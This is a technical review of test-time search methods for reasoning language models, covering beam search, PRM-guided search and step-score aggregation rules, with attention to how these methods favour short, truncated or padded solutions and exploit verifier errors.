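Reasoning models write a special marker when their reasoning ends, and then give the answer. The search that Huang and colleagues built around this marker works as follows:

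1. Extend each of m partial traces with its 2m most probable next tokens.
2. If one of those tokens is the end-of-reasoning marker, accept that trace as finished.
3. Rank the remaining candidates by average log-probability per token and keep the best m.
4. Repeat until enough traces have finished, then let the model write the answer greedily.

They tested it with m = 4 on 100 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For comparison, they ran a version that ranks candidates only by the probability of their newest token. In some runs the marker had to be among the four most probable next tokens, and in others among the top eight.

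| Method | Required rank of the marker | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search, average over the whole trace | top 8 | 92% | 2,609 |
| Search, average over the whole trace | top 4 | 91% | 2,632 |
| Search, newest token only | top 8 | 79% | 2,129 |
| Search, newest token only | top 4 | 89% | 2,609 |

With the average score, the search shortened responses by about a quarter and got eight more problems right. With the newest-token score and the lenient rule, it shortened them further and did worse than sampling, which suggests it cut off needed reasoning. The two searches used the same stopping rule, so the difference must come from which partial traces they kept.

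Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop. Their best evidence is that, when the search used the average score, the marker usually ranked first among the possible next tokens when it appeared, so tightening the rule from the top eight to the top four changed almost nothing. However, a search that accepts the earliest acceptable stop tends to shorten any model's output, and a wider search has more chances to find such a stop. If a search considers 32 continuations at each step and each has a 5% chance of ending the reasoning, at least one will end it in 81% of steps.

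The average score affects length less than it may seem, because all the partial traces at a given step contain the same number of tokens, and ranking them by total log-probability would keep the same ones. Unlike plain beam search, this method accepts a trace with the marker at once, without making it compete with traces that continue. In plain beam search, such a trace may score too low to stay in the beam, or others may push it out later. Under an average score, continuing traces can do this by adding very predictable tokens.

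Huang and colleagues ran plain beam search with a width of four on the same 100 problems with two other models. Its responses averaged 4,472 and 4,655 tokens, slightly more than the 4,142 and 4,526 for ordinary samples, while responses from their own search method averaged 2,972 and 2,946. Plain beam search scored 82% and 84%, against 81% and 82% for sampling, even though they counted a problem as solved if any of the four beam outputs was right. Agarwal and colleagues also found little or no gain from plain beam search, and no general shortening. But widths of four and eight are narrow compared with those in the translation experiments, so neither study rules out short or empty reasoning at a width of several hundred.

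Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by counting correct final answers. They did not check whether the shorter traces contained every step needed to support those answers.

They also used search results to train models. A faster version of the search, which samples whole steps and ranks them by average log-probability, supplied two of every eight training samples. On the full MATH-500 set, the 7-billion-parameter model then scored 93.0% with ordinary sampling and averaged 2,141 tokens, compared with 91.6% and 3,871 tokens before training. The same training without search gave 92.0% and 3,219 tokens. For another model, Qwen3-8B, average length on AIME 2025 fell from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%. A model trained this way writes shorter traces even without search, so its ordinary samples no longer show how much search has shortened its reasoning.

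### Beam search with estimated probabilities

Some programs can sample from a model but cannot read its probabilities. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses beam search under this restriction. At each step, the program draws N next tokens for every partial trace and estimates each token's probability by its share of the draws. It keeps the traces with the highest total log-probability, and a reward model chooses among the finished ones.

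Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1/C at each step. He and colleagues prove that, for some models, plain beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time when N is at most C²/16. To illustrate their construction, let C be 100 and N be 500, and let the model spread the other 99% of the probability at the first step evenly over a huge vocabulary. In 500 draws, the correct token comes up about five times, so its estimated probability is 0.01. Nearly every other draw hits a different token, and each of these gets an estimate of 1/500, or 0.002, far above its true probability.

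After a wrong first token, this model has only two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5. After the correct first token, the next correct token again has probability 0.01. The wrong two-token openings therefore score about 0.001 and the correct one about 0.0001, so the wrong ones fill the beam. Sampling causes this search error, because the correct opening would rank first with exact probabilities. The case is also extreme, since the proof covers values of C from 50 upwards and needs a vocabulary much larger than C⁴. At C = 50, C⁴ is 6.25 million tokens, far more than real vocabularies contain.

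Their remedy, confidence-filtered beam search, drops tokens whose share of the draws is below a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.005 removes every token drawn only once or twice and usually keeps the correct one. For a fixed length, the number of draws needed to guarantee a given reliability then grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². The ideal threshold depends on the probability of the correct token, which is unknown, so the practical version sets the threshold at 30% of the most frequent token's share.

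The guarantee depends on a strong assumption, that the correct opening is more probable than every rival opening of the same length:

log P(correct opening of t tokens) − log P(rival opening of t tokens) ≥ κ × t, for every length t

Here κ is a positive constant. With κ = 0.01, a correct opening of 1,000 tokens must be about 22,000 times as probable as any rival. This includes rivals that differ only in the last token and rivals that word the same correct argument differently. He and colleagues show that without some such assumption, there are models for which a beam of width one discards the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. A few rivals can violate the assumption if the beam is wide enough to hold them along with the correct opening.

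The basic form of the assumption also makes the correct token the most probable at every step along the correct path, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would find the correct answer in a single run. The theory explains how sampling noise can mislead a search when the model's ranking is right, but not what happens when the model ranks a wrong or degenerate trace first.

The theory also cannot explain length distortion, because every response in it has the same number of tokens. The search never chooses between stopping and continuing, so a short trace cannot score higher by avoiding the drop in probability that further tokens bring.

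The theory shows why discarding partial traces early can help. If a model picks the right token 80% of the time, it gets 40 in a row right about once in 7,500 attempts. Best-of-n needs at least one sample that is correct throughout, while beam search can extend a correct opening as long as that opening stays in the beam.

He and colleagues also tested a real model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 500 multiplications of four-by-four matrices, drawing 12 tokens for each partial trace. With a beam of two, plain beam search got 37.2% right and the filtered version got 38.8%, a difference of eight problems. Best-of-n got 33.2% with a similar amount of sampling. Widening the plain beam to four and eight raised accuracy to 48.2% and 53.6%, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found no gain from wider beams. The wider beams required more computation, and the two studies used different tasks and models. The final selection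 may also matter, because He and colleagues had a reward model pick from the finished traces, and a wider beam gave it more candidates.

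## Beam search guided by a step verifier: repeated endings and one-step solutions

Snell and colleagues found that beam search guided by a process reward model (PRM) can return solutions of only one or two steps, and that it can also pad solutions with empty steps at the end. The short solutions are unexpected because using a PRM should remove the search's built-in bias towards short output. That bias arises because a text's log-probability falls with every token, whereas a PRM can score a long solution as high as a short one, or higher.

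### The verifier and the search

Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, using 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. A prompt with four worked solutions led the model to write each step on a new line, so a program could split solutions at the line breaks.

They trained their first PRM on the human step labels released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but even best-of-n could easily exploit its errors. They suspect this happened because the labels were for GPT-4 solutions, while the PRM had to score PaLM 2 solutions.

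They then made labels without human annotators. They sampled 16 solutions to each training problem and had the model write 16 completions from every step. A step's label was the share of completions that reached the right answer, so 12 correct completions gave a label of 0.75. These labels are noisy. If the true success rate from a step is 0.5, its label is off by at least 0.125 about 45% of the time, although training on many steps averages out some of this noise.

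The search follows the step-level procedure described earlier. With a budget of N = 256 and M = 4, it starts from 256 first steps, keeps the best 64 and samples four next steps for each. Snell and colleagues also tried M = √N, which at the same budget keeps 16 partial solutions and samples 16 next steps for each. Weighted best-of-n then chooses among the finished candidates, using the PRM's score for the last step as the score of the whole solution. This scoring choice also affects length.

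Beam search applies much stronger selection than best-of-n. Best-of-n with 256 samples selects once, while beam search with M = 4 keeps the best quarter of its partial solutions in every round. If scores in successive rounds were unrelated, a partial solution that survived ten rounds would be about as rare as a one-in-a-million sample. In practice the scores are closely related, so the selection is weaker than that, but any feature the PRM wrongly rewards still has many chances to become more common.

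Lookahead search is a variant of beam search in which the model extends each candidate step by up to k further steps at temperature zero. The search then keeps or drops the candidate based on the PRM's score at the end of this preview. Ordinary beam search is the case k = 0. In the tulip example, an opening that multiplies three by four can lead to adding the last three tulips or to subtracting them. A one-step preview shows which comes next, but this helps only if the PRM scores that step correctly. The previews also use compute, which Snell and colleagues count as N × (k + 1), so with k = 3, a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates.

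### Results by budget and difficulty

With small budgets, beam search did much better than weighted best-of-n with the same PRM. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues also sorted the test problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 ordinary samples. In the two easiest groups, beam search with M = 4 became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. In the next two groups, beam search consistently outperformed best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

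Each group has only 100 problems, so a change of a few percentage points amounts to a few problems. But the later conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports broadly similar trends for two other models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-M.

One practical response is to choose the search method by problem difficulty. With a budget of 16, this nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-n with 64 samples. The comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

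### What the distorted solutions look like

The appendix to the 2024 paper includes several solutions found by beam search, with the PRM's score for each step. One problem is to find how many daps equal 42 baps, given that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The solution correctly converts 42 baps to 70 yaps and then to 40 daps. The score rises from 0.21 at the first step to 0.92 at the step that gives the answer.

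The solution then adds "And we're done!", a line calling this the final answer, and a restatement that 40 daps equal 42 baps, before repeating the two closing lines. These steps score 0.90 or 0.91, although the last scores listed drop to 0.64. Another solution correctly finds that 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361 = 1,600 and then restates the result several times, with scores between 0.91 and 0.94.

Such steps survive partly because the PRM estimates the chance that the model will reach the right answer from a given point. Once a solution contains the right answer, that chance is high, and "And we're done!" barely changes it. An empty step can therefore outrank a useful step in an unfinished solution. In the daps solution, the step that converts 42 baps to 70 yaps scored only 0.60.

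The same property could produce solutions of one or two steps, though this is an inference from how the scores work, not a finding of the paper. On a problem that the model often gets wrong, a sound first step should have a modest score, because the model can still make mistakes later. If the first step already states an answer, few later mistakes are possible, and the score depends mainly on whether the PRM rates that answer as correct. So among 256 first steps, the few that jump to a plausible answer can outrank every careful opening. A perfect PRM would favour only the correct answers, giving correct solutions with little reasoning, but an imperfect one would also favour some wrong answers.

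Snell and colleagues give examples of padded and very short solutions but don't report how often either occurs. Both padded solutions described here have the right final answer, so padding did not reduce accuracy in those cases. The examples therefore can't show how much either fault contributed to the decline on easy problems.

The appendix also shows the PRM underrating correct reasoning. One solution correctly finds the point on a line that is equally far from two given points. Its first step scored 0.61, but the next five steps, though also correct, scored between 0.01 and 0.03. The finished solution scored 0.39, even though almost any completion from there should have been correct.

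### Exploited errors or too little variety

Snell and colleagues think the diminishing returns probably come from search exploiting the PRM's errors. They argue that the PRM is mostly right on easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the PRM has learned to reward. On harder problems, the model is less likely to sample a right answer, so guidance is more useful.

The paper's evidence for this is indirect: accuracy curves and a few examples. A more direct test would check whether the PRM's scores for the returned solutions keep rising while accuracy falls. The poor results of lookahead search are also inconclusive. The 2024 paper treats them as a sign that a more powerful search exploits the PRM more, but at a fixed budget lookahead search also has far fewer candidates. The 2025 version attributes the results only to the extra computation, and suggests that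 lookahead might do better with a larger budget or a differently trained verifier.

Another possible cause is that the final candidates are too similar. If a model solves an easy problem 70% of the time, the right answer almost always wins a vote among 256 independent samples. But if all 256 candidates start with the same steps, they may share any mistakes in those steps, and the vote can't correct them. The harm would be greatest on easy problems, because a vote among independent samples works best there.

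Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) gives some support to this explanation. Beeching, Tunstall and Rush repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. Their beam search did very well overall, matching best-of-n with 256 samples on a budget of only 16. On the easier problems, however, it tended to do worse than best-of-n and even majority voting, especially with large budgets. When they examined the search trees, they found that all the surviving solutions could descend from a single high-scoring step.

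Their remedy, diverse verifier tree search, keeps parts of the search separate:

1. Divide the budget N into N/M independent subtrees.
2. In each subtree, keep the candidate step with the highest PRM score.
3. Sample M next steps from it and again keep the best one.
4. Repeat until the solution ends or reaches the maximum depth.

With N = 256 and M = 4, there are 64 subtrees, and each keeps one partial solution even if it scores much worse than those in the other subtrees. Ordinary beam search also keeps 64 partial solutions, but they can all come from the same opening.

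Diverse verifier tree search was better with large budgets, particularly on easy and medium problems, but beam search was still better with small ones. Both methods use the same PRM and keep one candidate in four at each step, so the result suggests that lost variety caused much of beam search's weaker performance with large budgets. But separate subtrees also prevent one opening that the PRM overrates from displacing all the others, so the PRM's errors may have caused the loss of variety.

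### Searching with uncertain scores

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) changes how the search uses the PRM's scores but not the PRM itself. The paper calls a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and analyses how often a non-viable one gets the highest score.

The risk depends heavily on the number of rivals. Suppose a search keeps only one candidate, and one viable opening competes with three non-viable ones. The viable opening's true score is higher than theirs by two standard deviations of the PRM's random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. One of the three rivals then gets the top score about 18% of the time. With 255 rivals, this happens about 78% of the time, because at least one of them is likely to benefit from a very large error. A wider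 beam is safer, since the search loses every viable solution only if non-viable ones fill all the places.

Joo and Klabjan prove that spuriously high scores for non-viable solutions become more likely as reasoning gets deeper. They assume that the PRM's errors shrink or stay the same at later steps, so the problem can occur even when the verifier does not get worse with depth.

Independent errors do not readily explain the decline that Snell and colleagues observed. Such errors are most dangerous when viable candidates are rare, which should mainly happen on hard problems, but beam search got worse on easy ones. Errors shared by many similar solutions fit that pattern better. For example, a PRM might overrate a particular way of phrasing a wrong argument. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that errors can be shared and treat them separately from random ones.

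Their method, maximin search, looks for a set of candidates that would still be good if the scores were somewhat wrong:

choose the set B that maximises min over δ of [average of (PRM score + δ) in B]

δ stands for the errors in the candidates' scores, and the minimum covers all the errors the method treats as plausible. Maximin search keeps candidates that combine high scores with low similarity to one another. Suppose there is room for two candidates, and three score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.80. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two. If those are near-copies, one mistake by the PRM could affect both scores, so maximin search may keep the candidates with 0.90 and 0.80 instead. Unlike diverse verifier tree search, it does not reserve a place for each opening.

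Maximin search needs no further training of the model or the PRM. It improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, and in 14 of 16 settings it did better than the methods Joo and Klabjan compared it with. These gains are good evidence that the way a search uses its scores matters, even with the same verifier. They do not show whether the returned solutions have less padding or fewer missing steps.

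### Long reasoning traces

The solutions that Snell and colleagues print are only a few lines long. Reasoning models write much longer traces, on which PRM guidance is less dependable. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that PRM-guided beam search does not consistently outperform methods without a PRM on long reasoning. They attribute this to the expected quality of steps, which either falls from the start or rises to a peak and then falls.

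Their method, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, halts the search when it detects the peak. A z-score states how many standard deviations a value lies above or below an average:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

If nearby steps had an average PRM score of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a step with a score of 0.67 would have a z-score of −5. Because the method compares each step with nearby ones, it can respond to a change within a trace without requiring every problem to reach the same score. Across several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes, it did better than both standard PRM-guided beam search and methods without a PRM.

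This is evidence that additional guided search can be harmful, and that a simple stopping rule can avoid some of the harm. The rule's effect on length depends on what happens after the search stops, because the model can still write a long trace if it finishes its solution by ordinary sampling, but not if it must answer at once. Since the rule relies on the PRM's scores, a false drop in them could stop a search that was going well.

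It is unclear whether PRMs are least reliable early or late in a trace. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that PRM scores become less reliable with depth. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which tested models that work with images as well as text, found higher training error at early steps. Its beam search therefore starts wide, to tolerate mistakes by the PRM, and narrows later to save computation.

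The two findings can both be right. Early steps are hard to score because much of the solution is still undecided, and late steps may be hard to score because they follow thousands of tokens unlike anything in the PRM's training data. The best point to narrow or stop a search may therefore depend on how long the traces are and how the PRM was trained.

A large PRM does not necessarily solve the problem. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports a test of a 72-billion-parameter PRM on traces that Google's Flash Thinking model and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 problems. The average step scores for the two models overlapped heavily, although DeepSeek-R1's traces tended to score higher. The paper concludes that the PRM has limited ability to tell the two models' traces apart. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores should also overlap if both sets of traces are about equally good.

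*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* also compares the length of the returned solutions, whereas Snell and colleagues give only examples. Tree searches, including beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, returned solutions with fewer steps and fewer tokens than best-of-n did, but they used more compute and were no more accurate. Best-of-n with eight samples had the highest average accuracy, though its lead over the best tree searches was not statistically significant. The averages do not show whether the shorter solutions are more concise or leave out steps that support the answer.

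Guided search can still help with long reasoning if the verifier suits the task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that steps are hard to define in a long trace. They trained a verifier on 2.5 million reasoning traces to score a trace at any token, and searched over blocks of text instead of steps. This improved DeepSeek models' performance.

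The unit of comparison can also affect length. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026), a small model samples several continuations, and a larger model scores them by log-probability. When the continuations were steps of varying length, the scores were biased by length, even after length normalisation. Giving every continuation the same number of tokens avoids this bias, but it does not prevent truncated reasoning, since an answer with no supporting steps can fit in a single continuation.

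## How combining step scores favours short or padded solutions

A process reward model scores each step separately, so comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. The rule for combining them can favour short or long solutions even if every step score is accurate. The step scores can also have their own length bias, which may add to or counteract the rule's effect.

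### Four rules for scoring a whole solution

The product multiplies all the step scores. The minimum takes the lowest score, and the mean divides the sum of the scores by the number of steps. Last-step scoring uses only the final step's score.

Suppose one solution has five steps that each score 0.95, and another has twelve that each score 0.97. In a separate comparison, a solution has four steps that each score 0.80, and a padded version adds four trivial steps, such as restatements of the answer, that each score 0.99.

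| Rule | 5 steps at 0.95 | 12 steps at 0.97 | 4 steps at 0.80 | The same 4, plus 4 trivial steps at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Every step of the twelve-step solution scores higher than every step of the five-step one, yet the product ranks the five-step solution first. The other three rules rank the longer one first.

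Padding raises the mean from 0.80 to 0.895 even though the original steps are no better. It raises the last-step score even more if a trivial step comes last. The minimum stays the same, so padding neither helps nor hurts a solution scored that way. When scores vary, however, a longer solution is more likely to contain a low score, so using the minimum mildly favours short solutions.

Multiplying the step scores discourages padding, but only weakly. Each trivial step scored at 0.99 lowers the product by 1%, whereas leaving out a needed step scored at 0.80 raises it by 25% if the other scores stay the same.

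The product favours short solutions for the same reason that log-probability favours short texts:

log(product) = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log s_T

Here s₁ to s_T are the scores of the T steps. As with tokens, adding a step can never raise the total. The effect is usually much milder than with tokens, because a solution has far fewer steps than tokens and a PRM often gives scores close to 1.

The usual correction is to divide the sum by the number of steps, which gives the logarithm of the geometric mean. This is length normalisation with steps in place of tokens. The geometric mean ranks the twelve-step solution first, but padding raises the mean from 0.80 to 0.89. The correction therefore replaces the preference for short solutions with a preference for padded ones.

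### Which rule suits which verifier

*Let's Verify Step by Step* defines a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct. Multiplying the step scores gives this probability if each score is the chance that its step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. The product favours short solutions, which is partly justified because a longer argument has more places to go wrong.

Multiplying step scores is biased against longer solutions when a PRM gives less than full marks to steps that are certainly right. If obvious steps never score above 0.98, thirty of them bring the product down to about 0.55 or lower. A skipped step has no score, so skipping it doesn't lower the product unless the PRM marks down the steps after the gap.

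*Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that multiplying step scores creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps, but accuracy hardly suffered. When the PRM chose from 1,860 solutions per problem, accuracy on the 500 test problems was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems.

The human labels in that work included a neutral category for steps that are correct but make no progress. Those two results count neutral steps as positive, so a restatement could get full marks. Counting them as negative should lower the scores of padded solutions, and it gave an accuracy of 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum. Accuracy barely changed, so it is of little help in deciding how to treat padding.

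The product makes less sense when a step score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Each estimate already accounts for the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. A solution that stays at 0.80 for five steps has an estimated 80% chance of success, but its product is 0.33. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends last-step scoring for such PRMs and reports that it did significantly better than the product or the minimum. The product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found that last-step scoring worked much better with automatically labelled PRMs than with those trained on human labels.

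Last-step scoring rates a solution only by the score of its final step. It doesn't penalize extra steps, so ending on an easy line can raise a solution's score. Snell and colleagues used this rule in the searches that produced repeated endings.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the task. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) used 485 prompts that require a chain of calls to tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. For each prompt, a PRM picked one of 30 attempts by a small fine-tuned Llama model. Scoring each attempt by its highest step score gave 60.25% accuracy, compared with 25.74% for the mean, 23.68% for the minimum and 23.06% for the product.

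Nath and colleagues report that the product was biased towards shorter attempts. This bias can explain little of the gap, since the mean and the minimum did almost as badly. Nath and colleagues attribute the poor results of the mean and the minimum to heavy penalties for wrong steps that the model later recovered from. The maximum instead favours longer attempts, because an extra step can raise it but never lower it.

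In a mathematical solution, a good step does not make up for an error elsewhere. Consistent with this, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that rating a solution by its highest step score worked poorly on mathematics problems, while using the mean or the lowest score worked well.

The rule for combining step scores affects some PRMs much more than others. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared three rules on MATH-500, choosing the solution with the highest score under each. With Skywork-PRM-7B, accuracy was 83.0% for the minimum, 84.4% for the last step and 85.8% for the mean. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, all three were between 87.4% and 87.8%. Adding up the scores of solutions that shared a final answer, as in weighted best-of-n, brought Skywork's three results within 0.4 points of one another.

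### Testing the rules by deleting a step

Two rules can reach the same accuracy while returning different reasoning, so accuracy cannot show whether a rule favours solutions with missing steps. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, examines this directly. The benchmark uses fixed pools of 32 solutions per problem, which the model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for GSM8K and MATH-500. The test runs as follows:

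1. Score every solution in the pool and record which one wins under each rule.
2. Copy one solution, the same one for every rule, and delete a single reasoning step. The final answer and the rest of the text stay unchanged.
3. Score the shortened copy afresh.
4. Put the copy in the place of another solution in the pool, and check whether the winner under each rule changes.

Zheng calls such a change a flip. Zheng compares the product with the geometric mean, the minimum and last-step scoring, using seven scoring models on both problem sets. The 14 combinations of model and problem set give 4,622 tests on 847 different problems.

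An example from the paper shows how deleting a step can raise a solution's score, whether the step scores are combined by product, geometric mean or minimum. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a product of 0.45 and a geometric mean of 0.82. If the third step is deleted and the other scores stay the same, the product rises by 43% to 0.65, the geometric mean rises by 5% to 0.87, and the minimum rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The geometric mean rises whenever the deleted step scored below it.

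A good PRM should lower its scores after the gap, and this can outweigh the gain from omitting the step. In the example, suppose that only the last step's score changes. It has to drop from 0.9 to below 0.63 before the shortened solution has a lower product than the original. For the geometric mean, a much smaller drop, to below 0.77, is enough.

The table gives the average difference in flip rates. Replacing the winning solution forces a flip, so the restricted tests leave out cases where the replaced solution had won under either of the two rules being compared.

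| Product compared with | Extra flips, all tests | Extra flips, restricted tests | Significant differences, restricted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 9.6 points | 9.9 points | 11 of 14 combinations |
| Minimum | 10.1 points | 9.0 points | 9 of 14 combinations |
| Last step | 12.7 points | 12.3 points | 14 of 14 combinations |

In all 14 combinations, the winner changed more often when step scores were combined by their product than by their geometric mean. In the restricted tests of these two rules, every change made the shortened copy the new winner, which is good evidence that the product makes solutions with omitted steps more likely to win.

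The size of the effect depends heavily on the scoring model. With InternLM2-1.8B, a general reward model adapted to score steps, using the product of the step scores produced flips on 32.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 5.9% for the geometric mean. With the more recent Qwen-7B PRM, the rates for the product and geometric mean were 4.0% and 3.2% on GSM8K and 8.2% and 6.9% on MATH-500, and neither difference was statistically significant. A pilot with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM was also inconclusive, with 13 flips for the product and 8 for the geometric mean on 143 problems.

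A flip does no harm if the missing step was only a restatement. Zheng therefore compared deletions that leave a gap in the argument with ones that do not, using 200 pairs from each problem set. In all 14 combinations, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting an unnecessary one. The difference was 41 percentage points for the Math-Shepherd PRM on GSM8K, but only 9 for InternLM2-1.8B on MATH-500. This suggests that scoring models react to missing steps, some much more than others. However, the two deletions in a pair almost always come from different problems, so differences between the problems may explain part of the result.

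Human annotators also favoured the geometric mean over the product when the deletion test led the rules to choose different solutions. Of 200 such cases, most annotators preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 and the product's in one. They had no preference in 84 and were split in the other two. But in 420 cases from unedited pools, most annotators had no preference in 374. So a deliberate omission can change the product's choice more easily, but there is little evidence that people would often notice a difference in ordinary use.

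Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown most of this. With the Qwen PRM and unedited pools, the product got 372 of 500 MATH-500 problems right and the geometric mean 369, and on GSM8K both got 447. Yet the two rules chose different solutions on 216 of the MATH-500 problems, and on 149 of those both solutions had the right answer. For reasoning about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean the best or nearly the best of several rules for choosing among eight solutions.

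### Verifiers that overrate wordy steps

Length bias can also arise in the step scores themselves, before any rule combines them. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the steps more verbosely. The same PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. One possible reason is that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so a PRM can learn to associate length with quality.

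Their correction has three parts. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token. A bias estimator, a second trained model, learns which part of the score comes from length and wordy style. Noise added to its input makes it rely less on the meaning of the step. Joint training then pushes the PRM's scores to be independent of length and the estimator's output to follow it. The corrected score is:

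b × (PRM score − c) − α × length

Here b is the estimator's output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the constants c and α set the strength of the correction.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by choosing one of 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the parts contributed as follows:

| PRM | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8% | 556 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495 |
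| Penalty and estimator, without joint training | 48.0% | 370 |
| Estimator and joint training, without penalty | 48.2% | 495 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313 |

The full correction shortened the chosen solutions by 44% and raised the number of correct answers by 22 out of 500. The penalty alone shortened them by 11% without improving accuracy, perhaps because it removes useful reasoning along with the padding. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the full correction reduced length from 325 to 203 tokens and raised accuracy from 71.0% to 73.8%.

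With solutions from two weaker models, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 0.2 and 1.0 points, while length fell by 32% and 25%. So the extra text that the uncorrected PRM favoured did not improve accuracy. The study scored each solution by its lowest step score, which gives no credit for additional steps, so the preference for length must have come from the step scores.

Zheng and colleagues warn that shorter solutions are not necessarily more accurate, and that a verifier that strongly favours brevity may select solutions that skip essential steps. They do not report how often the shorter solutions they selected did so.

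### Why average probability favours longer steps

Searches that score steps with a language model's probabilities instead of a PRM favour longer steps, even after length normalisation. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, a 32-billion-parameter model scored steps written by a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the average probability it gave them rose with step length on three sets of mathematics problems.

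Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, trace the effect to the first token of each step. A new step can go in many directions, so its first token is usually improbable, while the tokens after it are easier to predict. If the first token has a log-probability of −6 and every later one −0.3, a step of eight tokens averages −1.01 and a step of 60 averages −0.40, even though the two are equally predictable after the first token. In a real example from the paper, an eight-token step beginning with "But again" averaged −2.15, and a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41.

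Averaging over a whole trace does not remove the problem, because a trace with longer steps has a smaller share of its tokens at the start of a step. For each of 800 problems, Wang and colleagues generated 20 responses and kept the five that each of four probability-based methods ranked best. All four methods tended to rank responses with longer steps higher, while total length had a much weaker effect. These methods therefore favour reasoning with fewer breaks, which is not necessarily more reasoning.

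They tried two corrections. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average, which is simple but discards evidence about the point where the direction of the reasoning is set. The other uses linear regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens affects the score, then subtracts that effect. Models trained on responses selected with these corrections were on average 6.28% and 9.08% more accurate, respectively, than models trained on responses selected by an earlier method. The study is about choosing training data, but the same arithmetic applies to a search that ranks steps by average log-probability.

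The first-token effect also explains why fixed-length chunks avoid the bias. If every candidate has exactly 20 tokens, none can score higher by spreading the effect of an improbable token over a longer step. The exception is a chunk in which the solution ends, because it can be shorter than the others.

*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* compares a chunk-by-chunk search with one guided by a 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM). The chunk search subtracts the small model's average log-probability for each chunk from the large model's, then picks the chunk with the highest result. Both searches chose among eight candidates at a time.

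| Problem set | Tokens, small model alone | Tokens, PRM search | Tokens, chunk search | Accuracy, PRM search | Accuracy, chunk search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 159 | 311 | 173 | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| MATH | 652 | 589 | 492 | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| Minerva Math | 651 | 773 | 524 | 25.0% | 32.7% |
| AMC23 | 906 | 911 | 737 | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| AIME24 | 1,091 | 925 | 884 | 5.6% | 7.8% |

On GSM8K, the PRM search nearly doubled the length of the small model's traces, while the chunk search barely lengthened them and was about as accurate. On MATH and AIME24, both searches shortened the traces. The two searches also used different scoring models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed-length chunks. The large model's own solutions are shorter on the harder problems, which may partly explain the chunk search's shorter traces.

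Very long chunks lose the advantage. Accuracy was stable with chunks of 10 or 20 tokens, usually began to fall at 50, and dropped sharply at 2,048, when a single chunk holds an entire solution. At that size, the candidates differ in length again, and the large model can no longer intervene before a mistake affects later steps.

### The same search with a different verifier

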